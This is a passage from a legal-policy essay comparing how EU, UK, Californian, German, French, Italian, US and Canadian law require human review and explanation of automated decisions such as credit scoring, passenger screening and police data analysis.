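An applicant can contest a score only if they know something about how it was produced. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because she was not creditworthy enough according to an automated assessment. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret exempted it from disclosing more than it already had.

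The agency had told CK little of use. It said it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit, yet the operator had turned her down as unable to pay €10 a month. An Austrian court ruled in her favour in 2019, but the Vienna authorities declined to enforce the ruling. She challenged that refusal, and the court hearing the challenge appointed an expert. The expert wanted CK to receive the data used, the mathematical formula, the value she had been given for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores calculated under the same rule over one year, so that CK could check this information.

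The CJEU held instead that CK has a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, and the system's complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. If the real assessment differed from the one the company sent her, it must explain the difference. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result.

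CK might learn, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then check the date and correct it if it was wrong. She could also argue that a recent move is weak evidence of whether someone can pay €10 a month. Most customers would have learned much less from the formula, so the Court was right not to treat it as a sufficient explanation. But a simple explanation is easier to fake, and CK had already received information that apparently did not match the assessment the operator used. She needs somebody with access to the real calculation to check the explanation.

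The Court's answer on trade secrets partly provides this. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever access would reveal a trade secret. In *State v. Pickett*, by contrast, the defence's experts were to read the source code under a protective order. The European procedure protects the secret better, but depends more on the authority having the time and skill to examine a scoring model. That seems reasonable for a phone contract but would not be for a murder charge.

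The case also shows that the sum at stake matters little under Article 22. Nobody asked the CJEU whether losing a €10 contract was a significant effect, and it answered on the basis that the rules on automated decisions applied. A small monthly payment can still give access to something important, such as a phone number that employers can call.

### British and Californian tests of human involvement

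The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which includes credit scoring. The credit score's influence on the decision is therefore one consideration in the UK, whereas it was decisive in SCHUFA. UK courts may take account of SCHUFA but do not have to follow it.

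The Act also changed the rules for decisions that count as automated. Those that use sensitive data remain restricted. For most others, the law no longer requires a human to take part by default. The organisation must instead inform people about the decision and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention afterwards. The first lender in the example could therefore refuse all 1,000 applicants by software without fitting into one of the three EU exceptions.

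The Act does not define "meaningful" in detail, but the British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, had already partly explained the idea in its guidance on AI and data protection. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret the recommendation rather than apply it routinely, consider all the available data as well as other factors, and have the authority and competence to go against the recommendation.

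California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025, and businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules apply if the technology replaces human decision-making or substantially replaces it, which means that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. For a human to count as involved, they must:

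- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse the output and any other relevant information; and
- have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

If no such person is involved, the business must notify consumers before it uses the technology, give them information about its logic if they ask and, in many cases, let them opt out. A business can often avoid offering the opt-out if it lets consumers appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

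An earlier Californian draft was closer to SCHUFA. It also covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, such as a score that the reviewer used as a primary factor. The regulator removed this part after businesses objected that the rules were too broad. If the second lender's officers are trained, look at the whole file and have the power to reject the score, they count as involved under California's rules even if they agree with it 98% of the time, though the score may still be a decision in the EU.

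An advantage of the Californian test is that a business can organise its work to meet it. Training records and job descriptions are easier to produce than evidence of influence. But outsiders will find it hard to verify that an officer has met the duty to "review and analyse", and an officer with full authority may never have used it. The test will also have a limited effect on lending, because the state's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks and credit agencies handle under federal financial law.

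### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission proposed amending Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package that changes many other digital rules. The European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* lists the package as COM(2025) 837. The amendment would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. It would also let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

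AK Europa's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), a paper from the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to abandon the general ban. That is a fair description of the new wording, but the three exceptions would stay, and automated decisions outside them would still be unlawful. The change to the contract exception would probably matter more. Under current law, an online lender that promises an answer in ten seconds risks a finding that automation is not necessary, because a clerk could answer the next day. Under the proposal, the fact that a clerk could make the decision would no longer rule out the exception.

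The EU governments, which negotiate in the Council, have been more cautious. The digital rights network EDRi welcomed their first draft in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) because the changes to the structure of Article 22 appeared to be gone. The second draft preserves a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to an April note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The relief for lenders is in a recital, which allows an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if it could be made without automation. *Digitaler Omnibus DSGVO* (2026), a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticises this text as hardly different from the current law. That criticism is exaggerated if courts follow the recital, but recitals guide courts less firmly than articles do.

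Parliament's joint draft report in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from the civil liberties committee's earlier draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026), after which Parliament and the governments can negotiate a final text. The present Article 22 applies until they adopt one.

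The dispute in Brussels is mainly about when a company may automate a decision. A wider contract exception would let the first lender keep its automatic refusals and offer human review on request, but it would not settle which of the agency's scores count as decisions.

### Can anyone apply the test in advance?

An agency calculates the score, but how the lender later uses it determines whether the score is a decision. On the invented figures, the agency makes automated decisions when it sells scores to the first lender and probably does not when it sells identical scores to the third. If the third lender dismisses half its loan officers and begins to refuse everyone with a poor score, the agency's legal position changes without its knowledge. The agency therefore cannot know what the law requires of it before it sells a score unless it monitors how the lender uses scores.

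This objection is stronger against SCHUFA's test than against a rule based on the task or the sum of money. The consequences of a mistake also make it stronger. Unless it can rely on an exception, an agency that wrongly assumes its score is only advice has broken a prohibition, not just failed to give a notice, and may have done so for thousands of people.

Credit agencies, however, know more about how their scores are used than the objection suggests. They sell scores for use in lending, often advise customers on cut-offs and can require lenders to report back by contract. A lender could send the agency its refusal rate for each band of scores every three months, without naming any applicant. The agency could not rely on a clause in which the lender promises not to draw strongly on the score, because the Court looked at what banks do. Collecting such figures would be much harder for a small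 software company that sells a general ranking tool to hundreds of employers.

Legislators could make the test more predictable by adding presumptions. A score could count as a decision whenever the recipient applies a fixed cut-off or refuses more than, say, 90% of people below a given score, unless the recipient shows that its staff reach their own view. The percentage would be arbitrary, as speed limits are, and some lenders would keep their refusal rates just below it. The British Act already lets ministers specify when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful, and they could use that power to add such presumptions.

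The law could require every agency that sells scores about individuals for credit decisions to explain those scores on request, regardless of how much they influence the lender's decision. Even an applicant at the third lender could then get an explanation, which would close the gap that worried the CJEU. The harder question of influence would matter only for the prohibition and the right to a human review. Agencies would have to answer more requests, but they would no longer need to find out how each customer used the score before deciding whether to answer.

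## Limits on opaque and self-learning systems

A credit score falls under Article 22 of the GDPR if it effectively settles the decision, whether the agency calculates it with a points table or a neural network. Under other rules, the human control required depends partly on how the system works. European courts have restricted programs that rewrite their own criteria or that nobody can explain, and an American statute exempts some medical software from regulation if a doctor can check the basis of its advice. But the courts and legislators were worried about several different harms, and the property they chose does not always match the harm they cited.

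### Airline passengers and pre-set criteria

When someone books a flight, the airline records the name, itinerary, contact details, payment and baggage. A 2016 EU directive requires airlines to send this passenger name record (PNR) to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. Before the passengers arrive, the unit's software compares the records with databases of wanted people and objects. It can also apply criteria meant to pick out people the police do not yet suspect. The European Commission (2020) describes a unit that wrote criteria after the arrest of several drug smugglers. The criteria later matched the booking of a previously unknown passenger, who landed with four kilos of heroin.

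A Belgian human rights organisation challenged the system, and in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022) the CJEU upheld the directive but read it narrowly. The Court held that the directive's requirement of "pre-determined" criteria rules out self-learning systems that can change the assessment, including the criteria and their weights, "without human intervention or review". A person must also review every match before the unit passes it to the police. The police may not base a decision that significantly affects someone solely on the automated result, and where the reviewer and the program disagree, the reviewer's result takes priority.

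People can still change the criteria under the ban on self-learning. The directive requires the units to review the criteria regularly, and the Court wants the units to learn from experience so that they flag fewer innocent people. Suppose a unit flags passengers who pay cash for a one-way ticket two days before departure. If most of them turn out to be seasonal workers, an analyst can exclude people who make the same trip every spring. A program that made this change by itself would violate the ban, even if the new criterion was better.

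The Court's other reason was that AI is opaque, so it might be impossible to understand why a program produced a match. The reviewer would then have little to check, and the passenger could not show a court that the match was discriminatory. Passengers must be able to understand how the criteria and programs work so that they can decide whether to sue, although the authorities need not reveal the criteria at that stage. If a case reaches court, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

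This reason also applies to systems that the rule does not cover. A neural network that the unit trained once and then froze does not modify its criteria, yet it may be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. It is also unclear how the criteria may be developed. *A Directive altered beyond recognition* reads the judgment as limiting the use of self-learning algorithms for this purpose. But the Court's wording does not seem to forbid an analyst from using machine learning to find a pattern in old bookings, writing it down in plain words and approving it as a criterion. A person would then have reviewed the criterion before anyone applied it.

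### Rare targets and false matches

The review by a person matters because most matches are wrong. The Court stated that at least five out of six people whom the software identified in 2018 and 2019 turned out to be false matches. The figure goes back to the Commission's statistics. In 2019, software flagged 0.59% of passengers and the units passed on 0.11% after review:

*share of flags dropped = 1 − 0.11 ÷ 0.59 ≈ 81%*

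For 2018 the rates were 0.25% before review and 0.04% after it, so reviewers dropped 84%. The Court's "at least" five out of six (83%) is therefore correct for 2018 and slightly too high for 2019. The difference matters little, since the European Commission's *Review of Directive 2016/681* (2020) describes the statistics as not fully standardised.

The EDPB (2021), the board of the EU's data protection authorities, applied the 2019 rates to 924 million passengers, its estimate for one year. At those rates, the software would flag about 5.45 million people, reviewers would clear 4.44 million, and the police would receive the data of 1.02 million. One cause of the errors is that airlines collect the data for their own purposes and often have no date of birth, so the software cannot distinguish a wanted person from someone with the same name. If each review took five minutes, 5.45 million reviews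 would take about 454,000 hours, a year's work for some 280 people. The EU as a whole could afford to employ that many reviewers, but if each review took an hour, it would need more than 3,000.

A large share of false matches doesn't prove that a program is bad, because it also depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten in a million passengers are traffickers. The program recognises nine of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else:

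- Traffickers flagged: 10 × 90% = 9
- Innocent passengers flagged: 999,990 × 0.5% ≈ 5,000
- Share of flags that are correct: 9 ÷ 5,009 ≈ 0.18%

The program correctly flags 90% of traffickers and clears 99.5% of innocent passengers, but only about one flag in 557 is correct. If its developers cut the rate of false flags to a tenth, it would still flag 500 innocent people per million passengers, and 1.8% of its flags would be correct. For one flag in six to be correct, it could flag no more than 45 innocent people per million passengers.

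The same arithmetic applies to the matches that reviewers confirm. In 2019 the units passed on about 1,100 people per million passengers. If only ten per million were traffickers, at least 1,090 of those 1,100 were not. The real number of targets is unknown and may be much higher, since the databases include people wanted for many serious crimes. Even so, a confirmed match only gives the police a reason to look further.

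In *Mass surveillance of external travellers may go on, says EU's highest court* (2022), EDRi regretted that the Court upheld the directive. The Court accepted that the errors limit the system's suitability but pointed out that automated processing had already identified dangerous passengers. It also said that the system's suitability essentially depends on human review working properly.

That puts a heavy burden on the reviewers. In the invented example, a reviewer who dismissed every flag without reading it would be right more than 99% of the time, so a unit could not judge its reviewers by their accuracy alone. It could slip test bookings modelled on known smugglers into the queue and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewing the flags would not catch the tenth trafficker, whom the program never flagged.

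### Police data analysis in Hesse and Hamburg

In 2017 the German state of Hesse bought Gotham, a program from the American company Palantir, and ran it under the name hessenDATA. It combines police databases, case files, telephone traffic data and the contents of seized phones. About 2,100 people had access, and the police used it in around 14,000 cases a year. In some 12,000 of these, they wanted to prevent crimes before any specific danger had emerged. The files also include data on victims and witnesses, so a person who once reported a burglary could turn up in the analysis of a drug gang.

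Several people challenged the Hessian law and a similar law in Hamburg, which the police there had not yet used. In *Automated data analysis* (16 February 2023), Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht, struck down Hamburg's provision on crime prevention. It let Hesse's provision stay in force until 30 September 2023 at the latest, on strict conditions. For example, the police had to justify each analysis in writing and could not use data from telephone surveillance or undercover officers.

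The judgment sets out a graded rule. How deeply an analysis intrudes on people depends mainly on the type of data, the amount of data and the method, and the grounds that the police need become stricter as the intrusion grows:

- If the analysis reveals no more than officers could realistically find by hand, only more slowly, it may be enough to respect the purpose for which the police collected the data.
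- If the intrusion is moderate, the police need either an identifiable danger or a particularly weighty interest to protect, such as someone's life.
- If the intrusion is serious, they need both. Specific facts must point to a certain kind of incident in the foreseeable future and to the people involved.

Searching for a suspect's name and listing the files that mention it is a relatively mild intrusion. The intrusion is much greater if the software looks for statistical peculiarities without starting from a suspect or known facts, or if it rates how dangerous a named person is. Software that only identifies dangerous places intrudes less.

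Self-learning makes the intrusion worse. The court said that such systems can refine the profiles that officers use, create new ones, and "increasingly detach themselves from the human programming that created them". The police may use them only with special procedural safeguards. If a legislature wants to allow data analysis before there is an identifiable danger, the statute must explicitly exclude self-learning systems and limit the degree of automation. The police cannot meet this requirement by configuring the software more cautiously.

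The German judges cited the passenger ruling but distinguished opacity from self-learning more clearly. They noted that even a rigidly programmed system can be complex, and that the officers who use it and the people it affects may be largely unable to scrutinize it. A legislature that permits complex matching must therefore provide a protective framework even if the software does not learn. The court also suggested that statutes may have to provide for state monitoring of the software's performance over time.

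Human control comes earlier here than in the passenger system. The legislature decides which data and methods are acceptable, an officer gives written reasons for the analysis, and data protection officers can check a random sample. The police might therefore use a learned model, with safeguards, when specific facts point to a bomb plot, but they could not run it over every burglary file to look for leads. These limits protect people who have given the police no reason to look at them. They do much less to protect someone whom the software wrongly links to the bomb plot and who may face a raid the same night. The court did not have to decide what further safeguards complex software needs.

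Germany's data protection authorities drew attention to the criteria in May 2023 in the DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten!* (2023), whose title names both the police and the intelligence services. Bavaria's interior minister announced on the day of the judgment that the state would create a legal basis for its own analysis system, according to Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023). Bavaria's parliament passed the legislation in 2024.

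### French decisions by algorithm alone

France uses the exception in Article 22 of the GDPR for decisions that national law authorises. A 2018 law allows public authorities to make some individual decisions solely by algorithm. The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, upheld it that June in decision 2018-765 DC. The authority must state that an algorithm made the decision and must disclose the algorithm's main features on request. If a legally protected secret prevents this disclosure, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis for the decision. The algorithm may not process sensitive data such as health records. When someone appeals to the authority, it must reconsider the case without relying on the algorithm alone.

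The challengers argued that a self-learning algorithm can revise the rules it applies, so the authority would no longer know the basis of its decisions. The Council partly agreed, holding that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its rules without the authority's control and validation. It derived this limit from the duty to explain to each person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how the program processed their case. *Amendement n° CL237* (Forteza, 2018) had added the wording on explanation while the bill was before the National Assembly.

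Suppose a program awards housing grants and resets the income limit every night to stay within the budget. A clerk could explain a refusal simply by stating that the limit yesterday was €24,000 and the applicant earns €24,300. It would still be unlawful to base the refusal solely on the program unless somebody at the authority had approved the new limit. This result is sensible, but the duty to explain does not fully account for it. A better reason appears elsewhere in the decision, where the Council stresses that the authority must define the rules and criteria in advance. A public body that can be held accountable should decide who deserves a housing grant.

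The French rule is looser than the passenger ruling because it covers only decisions made without a human. An official who takes part in the decision could still use a self-revising program as an aid, and could get around the rule by signing whatever the program proposes.

### Italian teachers in the wrong provinces

In 2015 Italy hired large numbers of teachers under a national plan and used software to assign their posts. The software assigned some experienced upper-secondary teachers from the Bari area to lower-secondary schools in distant provinces, to teach subjects they had never taught. Lower-ranked colleagues received posts near home a few weeks later. By law, the procedure should have gone through each teacher's preferred provinces in order. The teachers could not find out why it had produced these results.

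Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato (2019), ruled in their favour in April, in judgment 2270. It did not object that no official had looked at the individual cases. The court wanted to encourage full automation for large numbers of applications that depend on objective criteria, because it saves time and prevents negligence or favouritism. But it treated an algorithm as an administrative rule in mathematical form, which has to meet the same standards as any other. The authority must disclose who created the algorithm and how, which priorities it follows and which data it uses. It must also translate the formula into the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can understand it. It was impossible to understand how the program had assigned the posts, and the court held that this was enough to invalidate the procedure.

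The education ministry argued that a similar program for transferring teachers only put official directives into mathematical form. The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) rejected this argument because the ministry had assumed, not shown, that the program followed the law. The court set out three principles for such programs. People must be able to know about the algorithm and understand its logic, a human must be able to check, validate or refute the result, and the algorithm must not discriminate. The court also refused to let suppliers rely on confidentiality, because a company that provides tools for the exercise of public power has to accept the transparency that comes with it.

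In its April judgment, the court accepted a program running alone on routine assignments, but in December it wanted a person who could correct the outcome. The December judgment also allows algorithms in decisions that involve discretion, whereas in April the court had said that discretion could not be left to the software. Stronger human involvement is reasonable when algorithms can be used for a wider range of tasks, although the court did not present the two changes as an exchange.

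According to the ministry, the transfer program was an ordinary set of instructions. It was opaque because the ministry had not explained it, and publishing the instructions in plain Italian would largely have solved the problem. But a teacher would learn nothing from the millions of weights in a neural network, so the Italian requirement is very hard to meet for deep learning, though easy for the kind of program that led to it. In the April judgment, the court mentions deep learning only to say that authorities need to test and update it constantly, which suggests that the court did not mean to ban it. But it did not explain how anyone could translate such a system into a legal rule.

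### Medical software that a doctor can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be a device. Since December 2016, a provision of the 21st Century Cures Act has excluded some software from that definition, as the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Summaries by two law firms, Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Covington (2026), list four conditions, all of which concern the software's intended purpose:

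- It does not analyse medical images, or signals from diagnostic equipment.
- It displays, analyses or prints medical information.
- It supports healthcare professionals or gives them recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables them to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

A program that recommends an antibiotic would probably be exempt if it shows the doctor the patient's kidney values, the recorded allergies and the relevant paragraph of a treatment guideline, because the doctor can compare these and disagree. A neural network that derives the same recommendation from 400 entries in the patient's record without giving a usable reason probably fails the last condition, in which case the FDA can regulate it. A program that looks for tumours on X-rays fails the first condition even if it explains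 every step. The exemption therefore depends on both what-properties and a how-property.

Wireless Life Sciences' *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) interprets the FDA's guidance to mean that machine learning does not trigger regulation by itself, and that what matters is whether a clinician can assess the basis of the output. This test applies whatever technique the software uses. It avoids the dispute over the definition of AI that has delayed the American evidence rule, because the Cures Act's criterion is what the software lets its user do.

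On 6 January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support software without asking for public comment, according to Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*. They add that the text does not specifically mention AI, although the FDA's commissioner presented it as a way to promote AI innovation. The new version more openly permits software that gives a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. A doctor shown one drug instead of three can accept it without having to choose between options. The same difference separates level 2 from level 3 for weapons. The law firm Katten notes that the software should also give the doctor relevant information about the patient and show what is known and unknown, which could include a missing blood test.

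The last condition concerns the software's purpose, so nobody has to show that doctors review its advice. A doctor with ten minutes per patient might follow the advice 99% of the time without opening the guideline, and the software could still be exempt. Under the SCHUFA judgment, by contrast, the decisive factor was how banks used a score in practice.

In America, a program too opaque for doctors to check does not qualify for the exemption, but it can still reach patients if the manufacturer satisfies the FDA's requirements. The FDA is now considering how to regulate devices based on generative AI, and in August it published a discussion paper that asked for views on risk assessment, evaluation before sale and monitoring afterwards (FDA, 2026). Its framework combines how independently a device acts with how much harm a wrong output could do, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber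 Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026). The Chamber supports this approach but wants the FDA to refine it. The two factors do not include whether anyone can explain the output.

### Change, opacity and error

The passenger ruling goes from systems that change themselves to systems that nobody can understand, and then to reviews that no longer work, all within a few lines. Change and opacity are separate problems, and errors can occur without either. Much of the software that compares passengers with lists of wanted people is neither self-learning nor opaque, yet it produces huge numbers of false matches because different people share a name. Requiring a person to review each output helps with some of these problems much more than others.

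Reviewing decisions one by one is a poor remedy for change after approval. Suppose a police filter flags people with a risk score above 70 and, over six months, lowers its own threshold to 55. Each file still looks plausible, so an officer who checks them individually may never notice. Somebody has to compare January's files with June's, and ideally approve every new threshold before it takes effect. In Baum and Laux's terms, the gate should be on the change as well as on the decision. American law offers one way to do this for medical devices by letting manufacturers ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes in advance.

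Human review can make up for a program's opacity if the reviewer can settle the question without the program. A date of birth shows whether a passenger is the wanted man, however the software found him. But no document can confirm a prediction that a passenger will turn to smuggling, so the reviewer must either trust the program or begin an investigation. Even a correct review doesn't explain why the program selected the passenger. If a program flagged mostly passengers with Arabic names and reviewers cleared nearly all of them, those passengers would still have come under suspicion more often than others. The CJEU expects reviewers to exclude discriminatory results, but they can hardly detect this pattern from a single file and need statistics on everyone the program has flagged.

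Unpredictable errors are hard to catch unless they look absurd, as when a program classifies a school bus as an ostrich. A reviewer who sees only flagged cases also never sees the ones the program missed. A hospital can reduce this problem by having doctors re-examine a random sample of the scans that the software classified as healthy. The passenger units could do the same with unflagged bookings, but they would have to check about a million to find one trafficker, because the program in the invented example misses only one per million passengers.

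### Would a frozen model be lawful?

A developer might try to avoid the restrictions by freezing an opaque model before use. The table compares how the restrictions would probably apply to such a model with how they apply to a simple program that resets its own threshold.

| Rule | Simple program that resets its threshold | Frozen model that nobody can explain |
|---|---|---|
| EU passenger data | Unlawful unless a human reviews the changes | Outside the wording of the ban, but probably unlawful on the Court's reasoning |
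| German police analysis before an identifiable danger | The statute must exclude it | Not excluded as self-learning, but the statute must restrict complex methods |
| French decisions by algorithm alone | Unlawful unless the authority validates the changes | Unlawful if the authority cannot explain the decision in detail |
| Italian administrative decisions | Possible if the authority can explain and test each version | Unlawful unless the authority can make its rule understandable |
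| US exemption for clinical software | Possible if doctors can review the basis of its advice | Not exempt, but the FDA may allow it as a device |

Freezing a model stops it from changing but does not make it easier to explain. In Europe, a frozen model might therefore satisfy a ban on self-learning but not a duty to give reasons. A legislature that objects to opacity should restrict it explicitly rather than rely on a ban on self-learning. Such a ban can also be too broad if it prohibits a simple program that updates its own threshold each day, when it would be enough for an official to approve each new threshold.

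The definition of self-learning also fits current technology badly. Most large language models do not learn from their users while running, so they do not change their own criteria. But their developers replace them every few months with new versions that may decide the same case differently. An authority that switches to a new version therefore changes the criteria, possibly by more than a self-learning fraud filter would in a year. The French wording could deal with this if courts took "validation" to mean that the authority has tested the new version on cases of its own. The requirement adds very little if validation only means accepting the supplier's update.

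### Testing instead of explaining

Medicine provides the best argument against requiring AI systems to explain their results. Doctors prescribed aspirin because it worked, and it had been on sale for more than 70 years when the pharmacologist John Vane worked out in 1971 how it relieves pain. Suppose one diagnostic program gives clear reasons but misses a disease in 8% of the patients who have it, while an opaque program misses it in 3%. Among 10,000 patients with the disease, the opaque program would miss 500 fewer cases. Most patients would presumably prefer the opaque program, even without an explanation.

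An explanation can also mislead, because a developer can attach a plausible reason to an output that the program reached in some other way. A language model can write such a reason for almost any answer. A careful test at least compares the program's answers with something outside the program. Experiments are needed to find out whether explanations help people catch errors.

Tests can also miss errors. In the 1990s, American researchers trying to predict deaths from pneumonia found that one of their models had learned that asthma lowers the risk. This was true in the hospital records, because doctors had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. The researchers noticed the error because they could read the model's rules. A neural network trained on the same records predicted more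 accurately, but the researchers decided not to use it with patients because they could not tell which similar mistakes it contained.

Testing accuracy also requires knowing the right answers. A biopsy or a year of follow-up can usually show whether a patient had the disease, but in passenger screening the right answers are mostly unknown. To measure, within about six percentage points, what share of traffickers a program catches, a tester would need around 100 known traffickers. At ten traffickers per million passengers, finding that many means thoroughly investigating ten million passengers, including those the program did not flag. If the police investigate only flagged passengers, the program will look better than it is, because nobody discovers the traffickers it missed. Explanation deserves more weight in such cases, since a reviewer can at least judge whether a criterion makes sense.

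Even a very accurate program can be wrong about a particular person. Someone whom the police wrongly link to a crime, for example, needs a way to contest the result, and the program's good test figures do not help them. Explanation therefore matters more when a public authority uses force or withholds a benefit than when a doctor and patient want the same outcome and can order another test.

Testing the program would nevertheless have helped the Italian teachers more than a court could, because they won their case only in 2019, four years after they received their postings. The law stated how to assign each post, so the ministry could have worked out a few hundred cases by hand and compared them with the program's results before it sent anyone to a distant province.

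## Canada's scoring questionnaire for government decisions

Canada's federal government tries to decide how much human control a system needs before it goes into use, whereas several of the European rulings on opaque and self-learning software came after an authority had started using it. A department that wants to automate all or part of a decision answers a questionnaire, and the resulting score places the project at one of four levels. The level determines how much human involvement, explanation and outside review the department must arrange.

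The procedure comes from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which took effect in 2019. The directive is a binding policy for federal departments, not a statute. It covers any technology that "either assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in decisions that affect legal rights, privileges or interests. It therefore covers a score that only advises an officer, whether or not the officer really follows it, a question that had to be settled first in SCHUFA.

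### From answers to a level

The current Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, in six groups:

| Group | What the questions cover | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Reasons for automating, groups of clients affected | 22 |
| System | Capabilities, who developed it, who answers for it | 17 |
| Algorithm | Whether it can explain its outputs, whether it learns during use | 15 |
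| Decision | The kind of decision and line of business | 8 |
| Impact | Effects on rights, health and income, how long they last, whether they are reversible | 52 |
| Data | Personal information, security classification, sources | 55 |

These points add up to the *raw impact score*, with a maximum of 169. Another 41 questions concern mitigation, such as consultation, data quality, audit trails and privacy, and carry up to 77 points. Departments do not subtract the mitigation points one by one:

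- If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the final score equals the raw score.
- If it is 80% or more, the final score is the raw score minus 15%.

The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the level.

How a system works adds little to this score. A program that learned during use and that nobody could explain would get at most 15 points for its algorithm, or 9% of the total, and could stay at the lowest level if its other answers scored low enough. In an older edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the share was under 5%. Amoroso and Tamburrini, by contrast, treat the use of deep learning in court as a compelling reason for the closest human control.

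### What each level requires

The table shows the main requirements in the directive's 2023 version.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Little or none | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Human involvement | None in the individual decision | None in the individual decision | Set points for intervention, and a human makes the final decision | As at Level III |
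| Explanation | General description on a website | Also an explanation to each client who is refused a benefit or service or faces regulatory action | As at Level II | As at Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Approval | None | None | Deputy head of the department | Treasury Board |

At levels II to IV, a department could also satisfy the peer review requirement by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal.

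The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to its *Progress on AI in government*, the changes include greater transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, better testing and monitoring, and more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. Peer review and the extent of human involvement still depend on the impact level.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which set out the proposals that preceded the amendment, was more specific about what humans should do. At levels I and II, people would help with quality assurance and could override the system. At levels III and IV, they would review its output for accuracy and appropriateness before making the final decision. In Baum and Laux's terms, the override is a switch and the required review is a gate, which the upper levels already had.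 The proposals also called for a notice to clients at every level and a record of complaints and overrides, and they dropped the option of publishing in a journal. The record of overrides would be especially useful because it could reveal a reviewer who never disagrees with the system.

### A backlog of benefit claims

When new information arrives about a Canadian employment insurance claim, such as a corrected record of employment, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. Such information has produced about 300,000 files a year since 2013. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a program for clearing older files. The program uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department can then close the "no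 change" files and give the others to its officers. Staff check a random sample of the closed files, and an officer recalculates the benefit if the claimant enquires.

The department's answers earned these points:

- **Project: 2.** Without the system, the service would not be timely or efficient.
- **Algorithm: 0.** The department said the algorithm was neither secret nor difficult to explain.
- **Decision: 1.** It concerns social assistance.
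- **Impact: 9.** Partial automation added 2 points. The other 7 came from answers such as "reversible", "brief" and "little to no impact", which still carry a point each.
- **Data: 18.** Using personal information, drawing on several sources and connecting to other IT systems added 4 points each. The remaining 6 came from smaller items, such as who collected the data.

The raw score was 30 and the mitigation score 29. The older edition of the tool, with maximums of 126 and 46, fits these results:

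*impact score = 30 ÷ 126 ≈ 23.8%*

*mitigation score = 29 ÷ 46 ≈ 63%*

The mitigation score was too low for a deduction, but the project was at Level I even without one. It therefore needed no peer review, no notice to claimants and no human involvement in the individual decision.

The department answered "no" when asked whether the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation. The same official had answered "yes" in an earlier edition of Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which covered much the same task, and that answer added three points. If a "yes" was also worth three points in the later version, it would have brought the score to 33 out of 126, or 26.2%, which is Level II. The department would then have had to consult an outside expert, notify claimants and explain any refusal individually, but it still would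 not have needed a human to decide. That requirement begins at just over half the points, more than twice the actual score.

The earlier assessment reached Level II with only 27 points, so the scoring must have changed between the two versions. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, the officials who run the tool call it a work in progress. Improving the questions is sensible, but the levels of projects assessed in different years are then not directly comparable.

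### Departments that score themselves

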